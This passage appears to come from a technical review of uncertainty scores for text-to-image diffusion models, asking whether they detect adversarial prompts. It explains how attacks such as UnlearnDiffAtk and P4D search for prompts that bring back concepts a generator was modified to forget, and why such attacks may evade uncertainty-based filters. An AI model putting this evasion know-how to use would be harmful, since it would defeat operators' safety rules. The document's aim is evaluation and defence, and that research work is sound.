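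Berry and colleagues call the last two drops in CLIP score large and very large effects, with Cohen's *d* values of 0.88 and 1.18. Cohen's *d* should be the difference between two averages divided by the spread of the individual scores. The published values instead match the difference divided by about 0.16, the margin given beside each average, which is probably the uncertainty of that average.

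Their significance test suggests a much weaker relationship. If it covered all 40,000 prompts, its p-value of about $3\times10^{-19}$ corresponds to a rank correlation of only about 0.045, where 1 would be a perfect ordering. The same test on the number of characters gives a p-value of about $2\times10^{-12}$, or a correlation of about 0.035. Berry and colleagues rightly describe the effect of length as small, but EMoE orders ordinary English prompts by length almost as well as it orders them by CLIP score, which measures how closely the images match the prompts.

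The relationship is so weak that the score would be of little use for picking out individual bad prompts among ordinary English ones. But the test is hard, because COCO captions are short, concrete and similar to the models' training data, so few of them should fail for lack of knowledge.

Neither of the two methods that Berry and colleagues used for comparison produced even this steady decline. DECU, an earlier method from the same group, also estimates epistemic uncertainty from disagreement, but it requires extra training of parts of the diffusion model. Gating entropy is much simpler and uses only the router's weights:

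$$H=-\sum_i w_i\log w_i$$

It is zero when the router gives all its weight to one expert, and highest when it weights them equally.

### Finnish prompts and the word "pizza"

The experiment with Finnish captions is a clearer test, because translating the captions from English roughly halved the CLIP score. Berry and colleagues treated 10,000 Finnish captions as out-of-distribution and their English originals as normal. EMoE's average score was 0.48 for Finnish and 0.37 for English, and its AUROC was 73.9%. DECU reached 57.1% and gating entropy 54.3%, both only a little better than chance.

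Gating entropy averaged 0.05 for Finnish and 0.02 for English. Its maximum with four experts is 1.39, using natural logarithms, so the router gave nearly all its weight to one expert in both languages. The experts could still disagree, because the router compares the prompt with short descriptions of style. A prompt can match one of these descriptions well even if none of the experts can draw what the prompt describes.

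At an AUROC of 73.9%, the scores for English and Finnish captions still overlap a lot. If both sets followed bell curves, a threshold that flagged 5% of the English captions would catch only about a quarter of the Finnish ones. Ordinary language-detection software would separate the two almost perfectly, so the experiment's value is as evidence that expert disagreement rises with unfamiliar input.

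A score from inside the model might still be useful, because a filter that looked only for ugly or distorted pictures would have passed most of the images generated from Finnish prompts. Those images were slightly more attractive than the ones from English prompts, with an Aesthetic Score of 5.92 against 5.74, but their Image Reward was much lower, at −2.14 against 0.27.

Some Finnish prompts contain a word that the generator can depict, such as "pizza". Among Finnish captions with that word, 46.67% fell in the quarter with the lowest uncertainty, compared with 21.54% of English captions with the same word. If the word made no difference, about 25% would be expected. The example images for these Finnish prompts also match the text better than those for random Finnish prompts, so the score depends on single words as well as on the language as a whole.

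A drawback of that sensitivity is that one familiar word might be enough to make the experts' predictions agree. Given "a dog steals a slice of pizza from a child", they might all include the pizza but leave out the dog and the child. Berry and colleagues show that the word lowers uncertainty, but they don't measure how much of the rest of each caption appears in the image.

They then translated 1,000 captions into 23 more languages. Across all 25 languages, average uncertainty had a correlation of −0.79 with average CLIP score and −0.73 with Image Reward. Languages with more native speakers generally had lower uncertainty and better images. These correlations are much stronger than the one among English prompts, partly because averaging over many captions removes most of the variation between individual prompts. EMoE looks better suited to finding categories of prompts that a generator handles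 badly than to judging individual prompts.

EMoE adds little generation time. An image took 3.58 seconds on average without it and 4.5 seconds with a version that drops the extra paths after the first step. The requirement that is harder to meet is a mixture of experts whose internal values the operator can read, which rules out generators available only through a company's interface. Berry and colleagues did not test EMoE, DECU or gating entropy on adversarial prompts.

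### Sampling other plausible parameters

Jazbec and colleagues avoid the need for experts by approximating the range of parameters that would fit the training data. They use the Laplace approximation, which places a bell curve around the trained parameters $\hat\theta$:

$$q(\theta\mid D)=\mathcal{N}(\hat\theta,\Sigma),\qquad \Sigma=\left(\nabla^2_\theta L(\hat\theta)\right)^{-1}$$

The matrix $\nabla^2_\theta L$ describes how sharply the training loss curves as the parameters change. For a single parameter with a curvature of 100, the variance is 0.01 and the standard deviation 0.1. If the curvature is 4, the standard deviation is 0.5, because a wider range of values would fit the data almost as well.

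The full matrix would be enormous for a network with hundreds of millions of parameters, so Jazbec and colleagues apply the approximation only to the last layer of the denoising network and treat that layer's parameters as independent of each other. Fitting the curve needs only 1% or 2% of the training images and no retraining, so the method can work with any diffusion model whose parameters are available. But in ADM, one of the generators they tested, the last layer has only about 14,000 of the 421 million parameters. The random changes therefore affect about 0.003% of the model, and gaps in knowledge that lie in earlier layers can appear only indirectly.

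To score an image, the method draws five new sets of last-layer parameters and generates one image with each, always from the original starting noise. As in EMoE, the fixed noise ensures that differences come from the model. CLIP then turns each image into a vector of features, and the score is the entropy of a bell curve fitted to those vectors:

$$u(z)=\frac{1}{2}\sum_j\log\left[2\pi e\left(v_j+\sigma^2\right)\right]$$

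Here $v_j$ is the variance of feature $j$ across the images, and $\sigma$ is a small constant, such as 0.001. If all the versions of the model generate nearly the same thing, the variances are small and the entropy is low. Jazbec and colleagues call this entropy generative uncertainty.

Measuring variation in CLIP features is meant to solve the problem of the zebra's swapped stripes. When Jazbec and colleagues calculated the score from pixels instead, it mainly reflected how busy the background was.

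### Earlier methods that score pixels

BayesDiff, an earlier method, uses the same last-layer approximation but draws new parameters at every denoising step and tracks the resulting variance through to the pixels. Jazbec and colleagues found that it gave high uncertainty scores to images with cluttered backgrounds and low scores to images with plain ones, including some with obvious flaws.

*Diffusion Model Guided Sampling with Pixel-Wise Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (De Vita and Belagiannis, 2024) estimates uncertainty without changing the model's parameters. At a given denoising step, the method estimates the clean image, makes five versions of it with different random noise, and runs the network on each. A pixel's uncertainty is the variance of the network's five noise estimates at that pixel. De Vita and Belagiannis call this uncertainty aleatoric, although it measures how the network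 reacts to noise in an image, not how vague the prompt is.

It's unclear whether a high or a low score should count as bad. A network that identified the added noise perfectly would return five different estimates, because the five noise patterns were different, so high variance can also mean that the network is working well. De Vita and Belagiannis describe keeping the 50,000 most uncertain images out of 60,000 in a test meant to remove poor images. This could be a writing error, but their method for improving images also raises the uncertainty of the most uncertain pixels, and it did improve the results.

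Filtering improved the generated images only slightly, as measured by FID. FID is the distance between a set of generated images and a set of real ones in the features of a trained network, and lower is better. Filtering lowered it from 8.21 to 7.88 in one of six set-ups and by at most 0.10 in the other five. These tests used ImageNet and CIFAR-10, so they included no written prompts, adversarial or otherwise. Stable Diffusion appears only in example pictures.

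### How well generative uncertainty finds poor images

Jazbec and colleagues compared their score with both pixel-based methods. They generated 12,000 images from random ImageNet classes, kept the 10,000 that each method rated best and compared each set with a random 10,000. The table also gives precision for ADM and a second generator, U-ViT. Precision is the share of generated images that fall within the range of the real ones.

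| How the 10,000 images were chosen | FID, ADM | FID, U-ViT | Precision, ADM | Precision, U-ViT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 11.31 | 9.46 | 58.9% | 60.9% |
| Pixel-wise aleatoric uncertainty | 11.39 | 9.20 | 58.8% | 61.8% |
| BayesDiff | 11.20 | 9.16 | 58.8% | 61.8% |
| Generative uncertainty | 10.14 | 7.89 | 61.3% | 64.1% |
| Realism score | 9.76 | 8.24 | 68.0% | 70.3% |
| Rarity score | 10.09 | 8.37 | 65.0% | 67.2% |

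Generative uncertainty clearly beats the other two uncertainty methods. The realism and rarity scores, which measure how far an image lies from a set of real images rather than estimating uncertainty, have much better precision on both generators. But generative uncertainty has the lowest FID on U-ViT, and combining it with either score lowered FID further, to about 7.6, so it detects some poor images that those scores miss.

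Keeping the images with the highest likelihood under the generator gave an FID of 11.86 on ADM, worse than choosing at random. Likelihood was higher for simple pictures with clean backgrounds, and the same bias led the reconstruction methods to give some unfamiliar prompts low uncertainty scores.

The high-uncertainty images that Jazbec and colleagues show are full of flaws, and many have subjects that are hard to identify. The low-uncertainty images look like clear, typical examples of their class. But FID and precision describe whole sets of images, so the results do not show what share of poor images the score catches or what share of good ones it wrongly removes.

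Some of the improvement probably comes from dropping images of difficult classes. Average uncertainty varied a lot between classes. On U-ViT, filtering also reduced recall (the share of real images that fall within the range of the generated ones) from 73.8% to 71.9%. The examples for black swans and Tibetan terriers suggest that the score also separates good and bad images within a class, but Jazbec and colleagues give no figures for this.

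Neither FID nor precision checks whether an image shows the class the user requested. A perfect picture of the wrong dog breed would pass both, as would a sharp portrait of a stranger when the prompt named a politician. Jazbec and colleagues' uncertainty score is computed for one image from one seed, so it could in principle catch an occasional defect, such as a fifth leg on a dog, that an average over seeds would hide. Averaging the score over seeds would give a score for the prompt. Jazbec and colleagues averaged it by class but left the use of such scores to future work.

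The standard version is slow because it adds 250 runs of the denoising network to the 50 that produce the original image. Using one extra image and half as many denoising steps cuts the added runs to 25 and raises FID on ADM only from 10.14 to 10.36.

These tests all used class labels, so they included no adversarial prompts. The method could be applied to Stable Diffusion, but CLIP features might be unreliable there. If a search uses a CLIP classifier to judge the images, as ATM does, the prompts it counts as successful may be ones whose images CLIP misclassifies.

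### Locating uncertain regions and changing the prompt

Perez, Elistratov and colleagues (2023), in *Risk-Aware Image Generation by Estimating and Propagating Uncertainty*, a workshop paper, did apply uncertainty estimates to Stable Diffusion. Their variant of the generator estimates uncertainty in the input, the latent and the finished image, and passes it on from one stage to the next. For a single number $x$ that goes through a function $f$, the standard rule for passing on uncertainty is

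$$\mathrm{Var}(f(x))\approx f'(x)^2\,\mathrm{Var}(x)$$

If the input to a function has a standard deviation of 0.1 and the function has a slope of 3 at that point, the output has a standard deviation of about 0.3. So when a generator is very sensitive to some part of its input, a little uncertainty in that part produces a lot of uncertainty in the image.

Perez and colleagues use the estimates to mark the uncertain regions of an image. This could be more informative than a single score, since a user might accept an image with an uncertain background but not one with an uncertain face. They also adjust the prompt to make the output less uncertain. The abstract mentions risk only alongside uncertainty, as something to estimate in order to identify failures, and does not define it separately. It reports that both applications work but gives no error rates and does not mention adversarial prompts.

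Adjusting a prompt until uncertainty falls can also change its meaning. For "a glass zebra on the moon", the easiest way to lower uncertainty may be to remove the glass and the moon, but the generator will then draw an ordinary zebra. A fair test would have people compare the new picture with the original prompt.

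## Do uncertainty scores detect adversarial prompts?

Only one study, by Franchi and colleagues, has directly tested uncertainty scores on adversarial prompts. It compared 1,000 adversarial prompts with 20,000 normal ones on four generators. PUNC, which compares the prompt with a caption of the generated picture, was somewhat better than chance on average at telling the two apart. Scores that compare pictures with other pictures were close to chance or below it. Judging by the published figures, PUNC's modest success may have little to do with the attack.

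### How the adversarial prompts were made

Franchi and colleagues took their normal prompts, which are detailed descriptions of ImageNet photographs, and altered them with a gradient-based attack called UnlearnDiffAtk. *To Generate or Not?* (2023) introduced this attack to test generators that developers have modified to forget a concept, such as an artist's style or a type of object. The attack searches for a prompt that makes the generator produce the forgotten concept again.

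SAGE and ATM need separate image classifiers to measure their progress. UnlearnDiffAtk uses the generator itself, because a diffusion model can act as a rough classifier. The model usually estimates the noise in a picture of a church more accurately when the prompt mentions a church, so the size of its error indicates how well the prompt matches the picture.

The attack's purpose doesn't fully apply to this test, because Franchi and colleagues used ordinary public versions of the four generators, which hadn't been modified to forget anything. They don't state which concept the search was meant to produce, which generator supplied the gradients, or how often the altered prompts spoiled the picture. They also give no examples of these prompts, although they print many of the out-of-distribution (OOD) ones.

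The missing success rate makes the AUROC hard to interpret. Suppose the attack spoils the picture for only 340 of the 1,000 prompts. A perfect failure detector would rank those 340 above every normal prompt and treat the other 660 as normal, which gives

$$\text{AUROC}=0.34\times 1+0.66\times 0.5=67\%$$

PUNC achieved an AUROC of about 67%, which could mean that it weakly detects an attack that always works, or that it perfectly detects an attack that works a third of the time.

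It also matters which generator the search used, because attacks often lose some of their effect on a different model. Franchi and colleagues describe a single set of 1,000 prompts, so three of the four generators may have received prompts optimised against another model.

### The results on four generators

The table gives the AUROC for telling adversarial prompts from normal ones, with Molmo as PUNC's captioner. DDPM-OOD and LMD have no results for SDXS, so their averages cover three generators.

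| | SDXS | PixArt-Σ | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | SDXL | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PUNC, ROUGE-1 precision | 64.1% | 76.3% | 63.6% | 63.0% | 66.8% |
| PUNC, ROUGE-L precision | 63.2% | 76.3% | 64.1% | 63.8% | 66.8% |
| PUNC, BERTScore precision | 74.0% | 73.0% | 45.1% | 72.7% | 66.2% |
| 2XDM, squared error | 58.3% | 49.4% | 53.1% | 57.5% | 54.6% |
| 2XDM, LPIPS | 36.9% | 48.0% | 53.0% | 55.2% | 48.3% |
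| DDPM-OOD, squared error | – | 39.6% | 50.9% | 39.0% | 43.1% |
| DDPM-OOD, LPIPS | – | 39.6% | 53.7% | 50.4% | 47.9% |
| LMD, squared error | – | 40.7% | 47.0% | 37.9% | 41.9% |
| LMD, LPIPS | – | 43.7% | 53.3% | 41.6% | 46.2% |

With 1,000 adversarial prompts, the standard error of an AUROC near 67% is about one percentage point. The three PUNC averages are therefore effectively tied, but their lead over the image-based scores is too large to be sampling error.

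BERTScore precision is the least reliable of the PUNC measures. It reaches about 73% on three generators but only 45.1%, slightly below chance, on Stable Diffusion 1.5. The figures for Molmo and Llama 3.2 Vision are identical here too, so it isn't clear which captioner produced the 45.1%. With LLaVA-NeXT, BERTScore precision reached 61.2% on Stable Diffusion 1.5.

Changing the captioner otherwise made little difference. PUNC's averages ranged from 66.2% to 72.7% across all three captioners, and its best single result was 81.0%, for ROUGE-L precision with Llama 3.2 Vision on PixArt-Σ. On microscopy, by contrast, detection had ranged from good to no better than chance depending on the captioner. If PUNC were detecting mistakes in the pictures, its results should depend on how accurately the captioner describes them. The near-perfect results on vague prompts also varied little with the captioner,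 and prompt length probably explained those results.

More than half of the image-based results are below 50%. The best average, for 2XDM with squared error, is only 54.6%. On SDXS, 2XDM's results range from 36.9% to 58.3%, depending on how it measures the distance between two images.

### Why 98% and 2% can describe similar detectors

The gap between the methods looks far larger in AUPR. PUNC averages about 98%, while the image-based scores average between 1.7% and 5.0%, with individual results from 1.1% to 12.7%. Judged by AUPR alone, PUNC would seem to have nearly solved the problem.

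As with the vague prompts, PUNC's AUPRs almost certainly differ from the others because they use a different positive class. Adversarial prompts make up 1,000 of the 21,000 prompts, so a random score would have an AUPR of about 4.8% with adversarial prompts as the positive class and 95.2% with normal ones. PUNC's results are near the higher baseline and the others are near the lower one. For example, BERTScore precision on Stable Diffusion 1.5 has an AUPR of 96.9% even though its AUROC is below chance.

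Some of the tests may also have used about 500 adversarial prompts instead of 1,000. Several image-based scores with an AUROC near 50% have an AUPR of about 2.5%, roughly half of the 4.8% expected with 1,000 prompts. On the vague prompts, scores near chance have an AUPR of about 9%, as expected.

FPR95 also depends on which class is treated as positive. The code released by Franchi and colleagues should show which one they chose, but the published percentages are already strong evidence. A false-positive rate is a count divided by the size of the negative class, so if the negative class is the 1,000 adversarial prompts, every rate must be a multiple of 0.1%.

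All eight of PUNC's ROUGE rates with Molmo are multiples of 0.1%, including 48.8%, 48.0% and 49.5%. On the 2,000 vague prompts, PUNC's rates are all multiples of 0.05%, as expected if those prompts are the negative class. A few other PUNC rates for adversarial prompts are slightly off multiples of 0.1%, perhaps because some runs lacked a few prompts. The image-based rates, such as 98.86% and 96.46%, are not multiples of 0.1%, so their negative class must be larger and is presumably the normal prompts. The positive class therefore seems to be normal prompts for PUNC's rates and adversarial prompts for the image-based ones.

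### What an FPR95 of 49% would mean in use

The two readings imply very different filters. Suppose one prompt in 1,000 is adversarial, so 100,000 prompts contain 100 attacks. This example uses ROUGE-1 precision's average over the four generators, 48.9%.

| | Normal as positive (more likely) | Adversarial as positive |
|---|---|---|
| What the 48.9% counts | attacks that get through | normal prompts wrongly flagged |
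| Attacks caught | 51 of 100 | 95 of 100 |
| Normal prompts flagged | 4,995 | 48,851 |
| Share of alarms that are real | 1 in 99 | 1 in 515 |

On the more likely reading, an operator would miss about half the attacks and still have to deal with almost 5,000 false alarms. On the other reading, the filter would catch nearly every attack but flag almost half of all ordinary prompts, which no public service could accept. An alarm would raise the probability that a prompt is an attack about tenfold on the first reading and only twofold on the second.

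Measures with nearly equal AUROC can also differ in these rates. BERTScore precision has nearly the same average AUROC as ROUGE-1 precision, but its average FPR95 is 85.1%. If normal prompts are treated as the positive class, it would catch only 15 of the 100 attacks with the same 4,995 false alarms, so one alarm in 334 would be real. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, it would catch about 6% of attacks while flagging 5% of normal prompts.

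None of this accounts for the compute needed to produce the score. PUNC needs a generated image and a caption for every prompt, so an operator would have to run both steps even for requests the filter then blocked.

### Two groups inside the adversarial set

The FPR95 and AUROC for ROUGE-1 precision imply that PUNC easily detects about half of the adversarial prompts but tends to rate the rest as more certain than normal prompts. If the threshold that flags 5% of normal prompts catches 51% of the adversarial ones, then that half scores above almost every normal prompt and contributes about 50 percentage points to the AUROC of 67%. The other half contributes only about 17 points, so on average those prompts score above just a third of the normal ones.

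Those two groups resemble two other sets in the same study. ROUGE-1 precision had an AUROC of almost 100% on vague prompts and about 35% on misspelt ones. When a set consists of two equal groups, its AUROC against the same normal prompts is exactly the average of the groups' AUROCs, because a random draw comes from each group half the time:

$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{mixed}}=\tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{AUROC}_{\text{vague}}+\tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{AUROC}_{\text{misspelt}}$$

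The table compares this prediction with the results that Franchi and colleagues report for adversarial prompts.

| | SDXS | PixArt-Σ | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | SDXL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-1 precision, predicted | 64.4% | 77.3% | 63.8% | 63.7% |
| ROUGE-1 precision, reported | 64.1% | 76.3% | 63.6% | 63.0% |
| BERTScore precision, predicted | 73.2% | 73.2% | 46.2% | 73.3% |
| BERTScore precision, reported | 74.0% | 73.0% | 45.1% | 72.7% |
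| 2XDM with squared error, predicted | 58.3% | 50.6% | 52.3% | 54.7% |
| 2XDM with squared error, reported | 58.3% | 49.4% | 53.1% | 57.5% |

The prediction also matches the unusual 45.1% for BERTScore on Stable Diffusion 1.5. Across all three captioners, 29 of PUNC's 32 distinct AUROCs for adversarial prompts are within 1.5 percentage points of the prediction. The other three, all from LLaVA-NeXT on SDXL, are 4 to 6 points above it. Every image-based result in the earlier table is within 3 points of the prediction. FPR95 follows the same rule if normal prompts are the positive class. For ROUGE-1 precision, FPR95 is 0% on vague prompts and 98.0% on misspelt ones, so the rule predicts 49.0% for a mixture, and the reported average is 48.9%.

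A uniform set of attacked prompts seems unlikely to produce this pattern by chance. The most likely explanation is that about half of the adversarial prompts are short, like the vague ones, and half resemble the misspelt descriptions. This conflicts with the description of the set as altered normal prompts. The attack might have replaced most of the text in some of them, or someone might have combined prompts from different sources. Counting the words in each of the 1,000 prompts would probably show whether the set is split this way.

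If the explanation is right, we can learn very little about attacks from the 67%. PUNC's near-perfect result on the short half would be the length effect again, and PUNC would also flag an unaltered "An image of tiger shark". In the other half, PUNC would rank attacked prompts about where it ranks misspelt ones, which is below most normal prompts. The results don't show any effect of the attack itself on the score in either half.

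### Are adversarial prompts ambiguous?

Franchi and colleagues list the adversarial set under aleatoric uncertainty in a table, next to the vague and damaged prompts. They don't argue for this classification, and their main text names only the vague and damaged prompts as tests of aleatoric uncertainty.

Their definition concerns the range of images that accompany a text, and some of the prompts found by search would fit it. "A photo of a bat and a ball" can reasonably yield an animal or sports equipment. But "A photo of a cat fighting fish" clearly describes a picture with a cat in it, and Stable Diffusion 2.1 still gets it wrong.

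Garbled prompts are harder to classify because few or no real images accompany such text, which leaves little or nothing to apply the definition to. One test is to ask several people what image they would expect from the altered prompt. If they agreed, little of the uncertainty would come from the prompt. Another test is to train the generator on altered prompts paired with the right pictures. If it then handled new altered prompts correctly, more data would have removed the uncertainty, which makes it epistemic by definition.

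The results for 2XDM don't support the aleatoric label either. If adversarial prompts allowed many different pictures, two pictures from different noise seeds should differ more than usual, but 2XDM's average AUROCs were 54.6% and 48.3%, close to the 50% expected by chance. This is only weak evidence that the pictures were no more varied than normal, because squared error and LPIPS measure differences in meaning poorly.

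Franchi and colleagues use precision to measure aleatoric uncertainty and recall to measure epistemic uncertainty. Because they label adversarial prompts as aleatoric and OOD prompts as epistemic, they report precision for the first group and recall for the second, and never compare the two on the same score.

### Telling attacks from unfamiliar prompts

An operator might want to block an attack but help a user who asks for something rare in the generator's training data. That requires a score, or a combination of scores, that separates adversarial from OOD prompts. Franchi and colleagues don't test this separation, but one of their supplementary tables offers indirect evidence. For each set of prompts, the table gives the AUROC of BERTScore recall divided by the AUROC of BERTScore precision, with Molmo as captioner.

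A ratio alone doesn't show whether either score works. Dividing an AUROC of 60% by one of 50% gives 1.2, and so does dividing 30% by 25%. Readers can recover the separate values approximately, because the study reports recall for the OOD sets and precision for the others.

| | Recall ÷ precision | Precision AUROC (approx.) | Recall AUROC (approx.) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microscopy | 2.25 | 40% | 89% |
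| Remote sensing | 1.65 | 45% | 74% |
| Textures | 1.12 | 51% | 57% |
| Misspelt | 0.45 | 74% | 33% |
| Adversarial | 0.30 | 66% | 20% |
| Vague | 0.06 | 59% | 4% |

The lower three rows depend on the duplicated BERTScore figures, so their exact values are doubtful. But the recall AUROC for adversarial prompts can't be above 30% whatever the correct precision is, because precision can't exceed 100%.

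On average, recall uncertainty is higher for OOD prompts than for normal ones and much lower for adversarial prompts. Precision uncertainty shows roughly the opposite pattern, at least for microscopy and remote sensing. A rule that treats high recall uncertainty as a sign of an unfamiliar prompt and high precision uncertainty as a sign of an attack would fit these averages, so the scores appear at first to separate the groups.

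Each AUROC compares one group with normal prompts, so the two AUROCs do not show how well the scores separate adversarial prompts from OOD prompts. Suppose the scores of normal prompts are spread evenly from 0 to 100, every OOD prompt scores 67, and every adversarial prompt scores 68. The AUROCs against normal prompts are then about 67% and 68%, but a direct comparison of the two groups gives 100% because every adversarial prompt scores higher than every OOD prompt. If both groups instead had the same wide spread of scores around those averages, a direct comparison would give about 50%.

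Results on opposite sides of 50% are more informative. For recall, the lowest possible AUROC between OOD and adversarial prompts is roughly the OOD result multiplied by one minus the adversarial result. For microscopy, that is 0.89 × 0.80, or 71%. This worst case would occur if 89% of the microscopy prompts scored near the top and the rest at the very bottom, while 20% of the adversarial prompts scored above the top group and the other 80% near the bottom. The same calculation gives 59% for remote sensing and 46% for textures, so better-than-chance separation isn't guaranteed for textures. These figures are rough because they treat averages over four generators as if they came from one.

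So recall probably would separate these particular adversarial prompts from microscopy prompts. The harder problem is to know what it would be separating.

### The problem of prompt length

ROUGE makes the role of length easy to see. ROUGE-1 precision and recall count the same matching words and differ only in which text's length they divide by, so if at least one word matches,

$$\frac{\text{recall}}{\text{precision}}=\frac{\text{words in the caption}}{\text{words in the prompt}}$$

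The matching words cancel out, so the ratio between ROUGE recall and precision depends only on the lengths of the caption and the prompt. For a 100-word caption, the ratio is 2 with a 50-word prompt and 20 with a 5-word prompt, whatever the picture shows. BERTScore doesn't follow this rule exactly, but prompt length should shift its ratio in the same direction.

The ratio table follows this pattern. Vague prompts, which are short, have the lowest ratio. OOD prompts have the highest ratios, and Franchi and colleagues' published OOD examples are between 38 and about 85 words long. Adversarial prompts fall between vague and misspelt prompts, as expected for a mixture of those two groups. The average of 4% and 33% is about 18%, close to the 20% recovered for adversarial recall.

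Length cannot explain the whole pattern, because the normal prompts are also detailed and the ratios for the three OOD domains differ a lot. Image quality, the captioner's knowledge of each domain and the wording of the prompts could all contribute. But if length explains most of the pattern, the scores that seem to mark an attack would reverse if the lengths did. For example, a five-word request for an unusual pollen grain would look like an attack, and an attacked version of a 60-word description of a tissue sample would look like a benign but unfamiliar prompt.

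### Prompts that belong to both groups

Some adversarial prompts are also out-of-distribution. *Certifying Concept Unlearning in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) estimates an upper limit on how often attacks can bring back a concept that a generator was meant to forget. An attack called P4D exceeded this limit on a generator modified to forget artistic styles. The paper attributes this to some P4D prompts having almost no meaning in common with the concept they bring back, and it lists such prompts as out-of-distribution examples. It also argues that they are unrealistic in the situations where people would use unlearning as a defence.

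The text of such a prompt is unfamiliar, even if the style it produces is common in the training data. If someone attacked a prompt about microscopy, both the text and the subject would be unfamiliar. If a test required each prompt to be labeled either adversarial or OOD, the label would depend on how the researcher had collected the prompt. SAGE's prompt about a cat teaching a horse to walk would raise the same problem.

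It makes more sense to record separately whether a prompt came from an adversarial search, whether its subject is unfamiliar and whether its text is unusual. An uncertainty score might respond to unusual text whether or not the prompt is an attack. It would then appear to detect attacks, but would respond just as strongly to a Finnish caption.

### The experiment that is missing

No later study appears to have directly compared uncertainty scores on adversarial and out-of-distribution (OOD) prompts. In a useful test, one writer would describe familiar and unfamiliar subjects in the same style and range of lengths. Each description would then appear in three versions.

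| | Unchanged | Random edit | Searched edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar subject | normal prompt | accidental damage | attack on a normal prompt |
| Unfamiliar subject | OOD prompt | accidental damage to an OOD prompt | attack on an OOD prompt |

The random edits should change as many characters as the searched ones, because otherwise a score could detect an attack merely by responding to damaged text. Comparing the last two columns would then show whether searched edits affect the score in a way that random edits do not. Comparing the rows would show how strongly the score responds to an unfamiliar subject.

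The attacks should include both fluent and garbled prompts, and the search for them should run on the same generator that produces the pictures. A separate test could then run the same prompts on other generators. People would have to check that each original prompt works, that the edit preserves its meaning, and that the edited prompt produces a wrong picture. Edited prompts that still produce correct pictures should stay in the data under their own label, because they would show whether a score detects the failure or only the strange text.

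The researchers should run each prompt on several noise seeds and score it with PUNC's recall and precision, a comparison of the images by meaning, and, where possible, an estimate from inside the model. They should also use the number of words in the prompt as a baseline score, because an uncertainty method that detects adversarial prompts no better than a word count gives no reason to think it measures uncertainty.

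The results should give the AUROC for adversarial against normal prompts, OOD against normal prompts, and adversarial against OOD prompts. They should also give the share of attacks caught when the detector wrongly flags 1% or 5% of normal prompts. With 500 prompts in each group, the standard error of an AUROC near 50% would be just under two percentage points, so the study wouldn't need to be very large to find a useful difference.

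If researchers combine several scores into one detector, they should fit it on some attacks and some unfamiliar domains and test it on others. Otherwise the detector might learn to rely on the word "cells" in microscopy prompts and the odd word fragments that one search method adds. It would separate attacks from unfamiliar domains almost perfectly in a test set with those same cues, but fail on satellite images and on any attack phrased in good English.

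## Why might an attack leave uncertainty low?

Until someone runs that experiment, predictions about how uncertainty scores respond to attacks must rest on how the attacks and scores work and on evidence from image classifiers. Researchers have studied the same question in classifiers since at least 2017.

### Why uncertainty should rise

Few training captions end in five random characters or blend words from several languages. If a search produces such text, the generator has had little chance to learn what it should show, so models that agree about ordinary captions may disagree about it. Berry and colleagues tested a mixture of experts and found that the experts disagreed more about Finnish captions than about the English originals.

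Early work on classifiers relied on the same reasoning. *Dropout Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks with Alpha-divergences* (2017) used dropout, a technique that randomly switches off parts of a network. If dropout stays on after training, each run uses a slightly different network, and the spread of the answers estimates epistemic uncertainty. The spread should grow for adversarial images if they lie outside the training distribution. In the experiments, the spread helped distinguish adversarial images from ordinary test images, and the paper calls the approach a viable way to identify attacks.

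*Understanding Measures of Uncertainty for Adversarial Example Detection* (2018) also supports this view but shows a weakness in dropout. When dropout was used to map the uncertainty of a network trained on handwritten digits, the map had gaps where the estimate missed some of the uncertainty that a full Bayesian calculation should give. An adversarial image that fell into such a gap would get a low uncertainty estimate, as a normal image would.

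The argument also depends on the attack producing unfamiliar text. "A photo of a cat fighting fish" contains only common words, so an uncertainty score is unlikely to rise before errors appear in the picture.

### Mistakes that repeat on every seed

Franchi and colleagues base 2XDM on the idea that the more uncertain a generator is, the more its images from the same prompt will differ. But a generator can be consistent without being correct. The table sorts failures by both properties and includes two harmless kinds of prompt for comparison. "Right" means that the image shows what the prompt's writer wanted.

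| | Pictures agree across seeds | Pictures differ across seeds |
|---|---|---|
| Right content | a clear, familiar prompt; a successful safety-directed attack | a vague prompt |
| Wrong content | a cat "fighting fish"; an added embedding that always gives a car; a triggered backdoor; a rewriting step that always adds the same concept | a typing error with two readings; a prompt that loses an object on some seeds; an ordinary prompt with an occasional bad seed |

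2XDM can only flag cases in the right-hand column. It would flag a harmless vague prompt but miss the fighting fish, because nearly all of the fighting fish pictures lack the cat. It would also miss the cat "tracking" bears, where Liu and colleagues found that 96% of pictures had no cat.

Unfamiliar words can produce stable pictures too. *An Exploration of Default Images in Text-to-Image Generation* (Simonen, Kiviniemi and colleagues, 2025) studied how the commercial generator Midjourney responds to such words. Midjourney may return what the paper calls a default image, which looks much the same for many unrelated prompts. For example, "pagpag" is a Tagalog word for a dish made from discarded food, but the prompt can produce a painting of a woman with a cloud over her face. The subject and style of a default image can be very stable, so pictures from different seeds would probably look alike.

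Simonen and colleagues searched for default images by grouping more than 750,000 Midjourney images by appearance and looking for groups whose prompts had little in common. 2XDM could not find default images this way because it never compares images from different prompts. Default images might help explain why 2XDM assigned lower uncertainty to microscopy prompts than to normal ones, although Midjourney was not among the generators in that test.

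Comparing models could still reveal the problem. If each of four models had its own default image for "pagpag", each would be consistent across seeds but they would disagree with each other. But a familiar word in the prompt could hide this disagreement. Simonen and colleagues describe known concepts as magnets that overshadow unknown ones. The word "pizza" similarly lowered expert disagreement about Finnish captions.

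### What a generator knows and what it may show

Epistemic uncertainty depends on what a model has learned, so it doesn't change with the safety rules its operator chooses. Suppose a hospital and a children's game use the same generator, and only the game forbids pictures of blood. A prompt for a picture of a blood sample gets the same uncertainty score in both places, so no single threshold on that score can match both rules.

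Attacks that try to get around a safety rule often seek content that is common in the generator's training data. If the rule is "no dogs", the attacker wants pictures of dogs, which appear in a huge number of training images. The experts in a mixture should therefore make similar predictions when generating a dog, and pictures from different seeds should all show one.

The search may even favour prompts that the generator is confident about. UnlearnDiffAtk scores prompts using the generator's own noise estimates, so a high-scoring prompt is one that the generator strongly associates with the forbidden picture, even if the text looks odd to a person.

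Franchi and colleagues also suggest using uncertainty to check whether a generator can reproduce politicians or copyrighted characters. Here low uncertainty is the warning sign, because it suggests that the generator can depict the subject and so could be misused. In their results, Stable Diffusion 1.5 usually drew a recognisable Mickey Mouse but rarely a recognisable Donald Duck. A filter that blocked prompts with high uncertainty would therefore tend to stop Donald Duck and let Mickey Mouse through, even if the operator wanted to forbid both.

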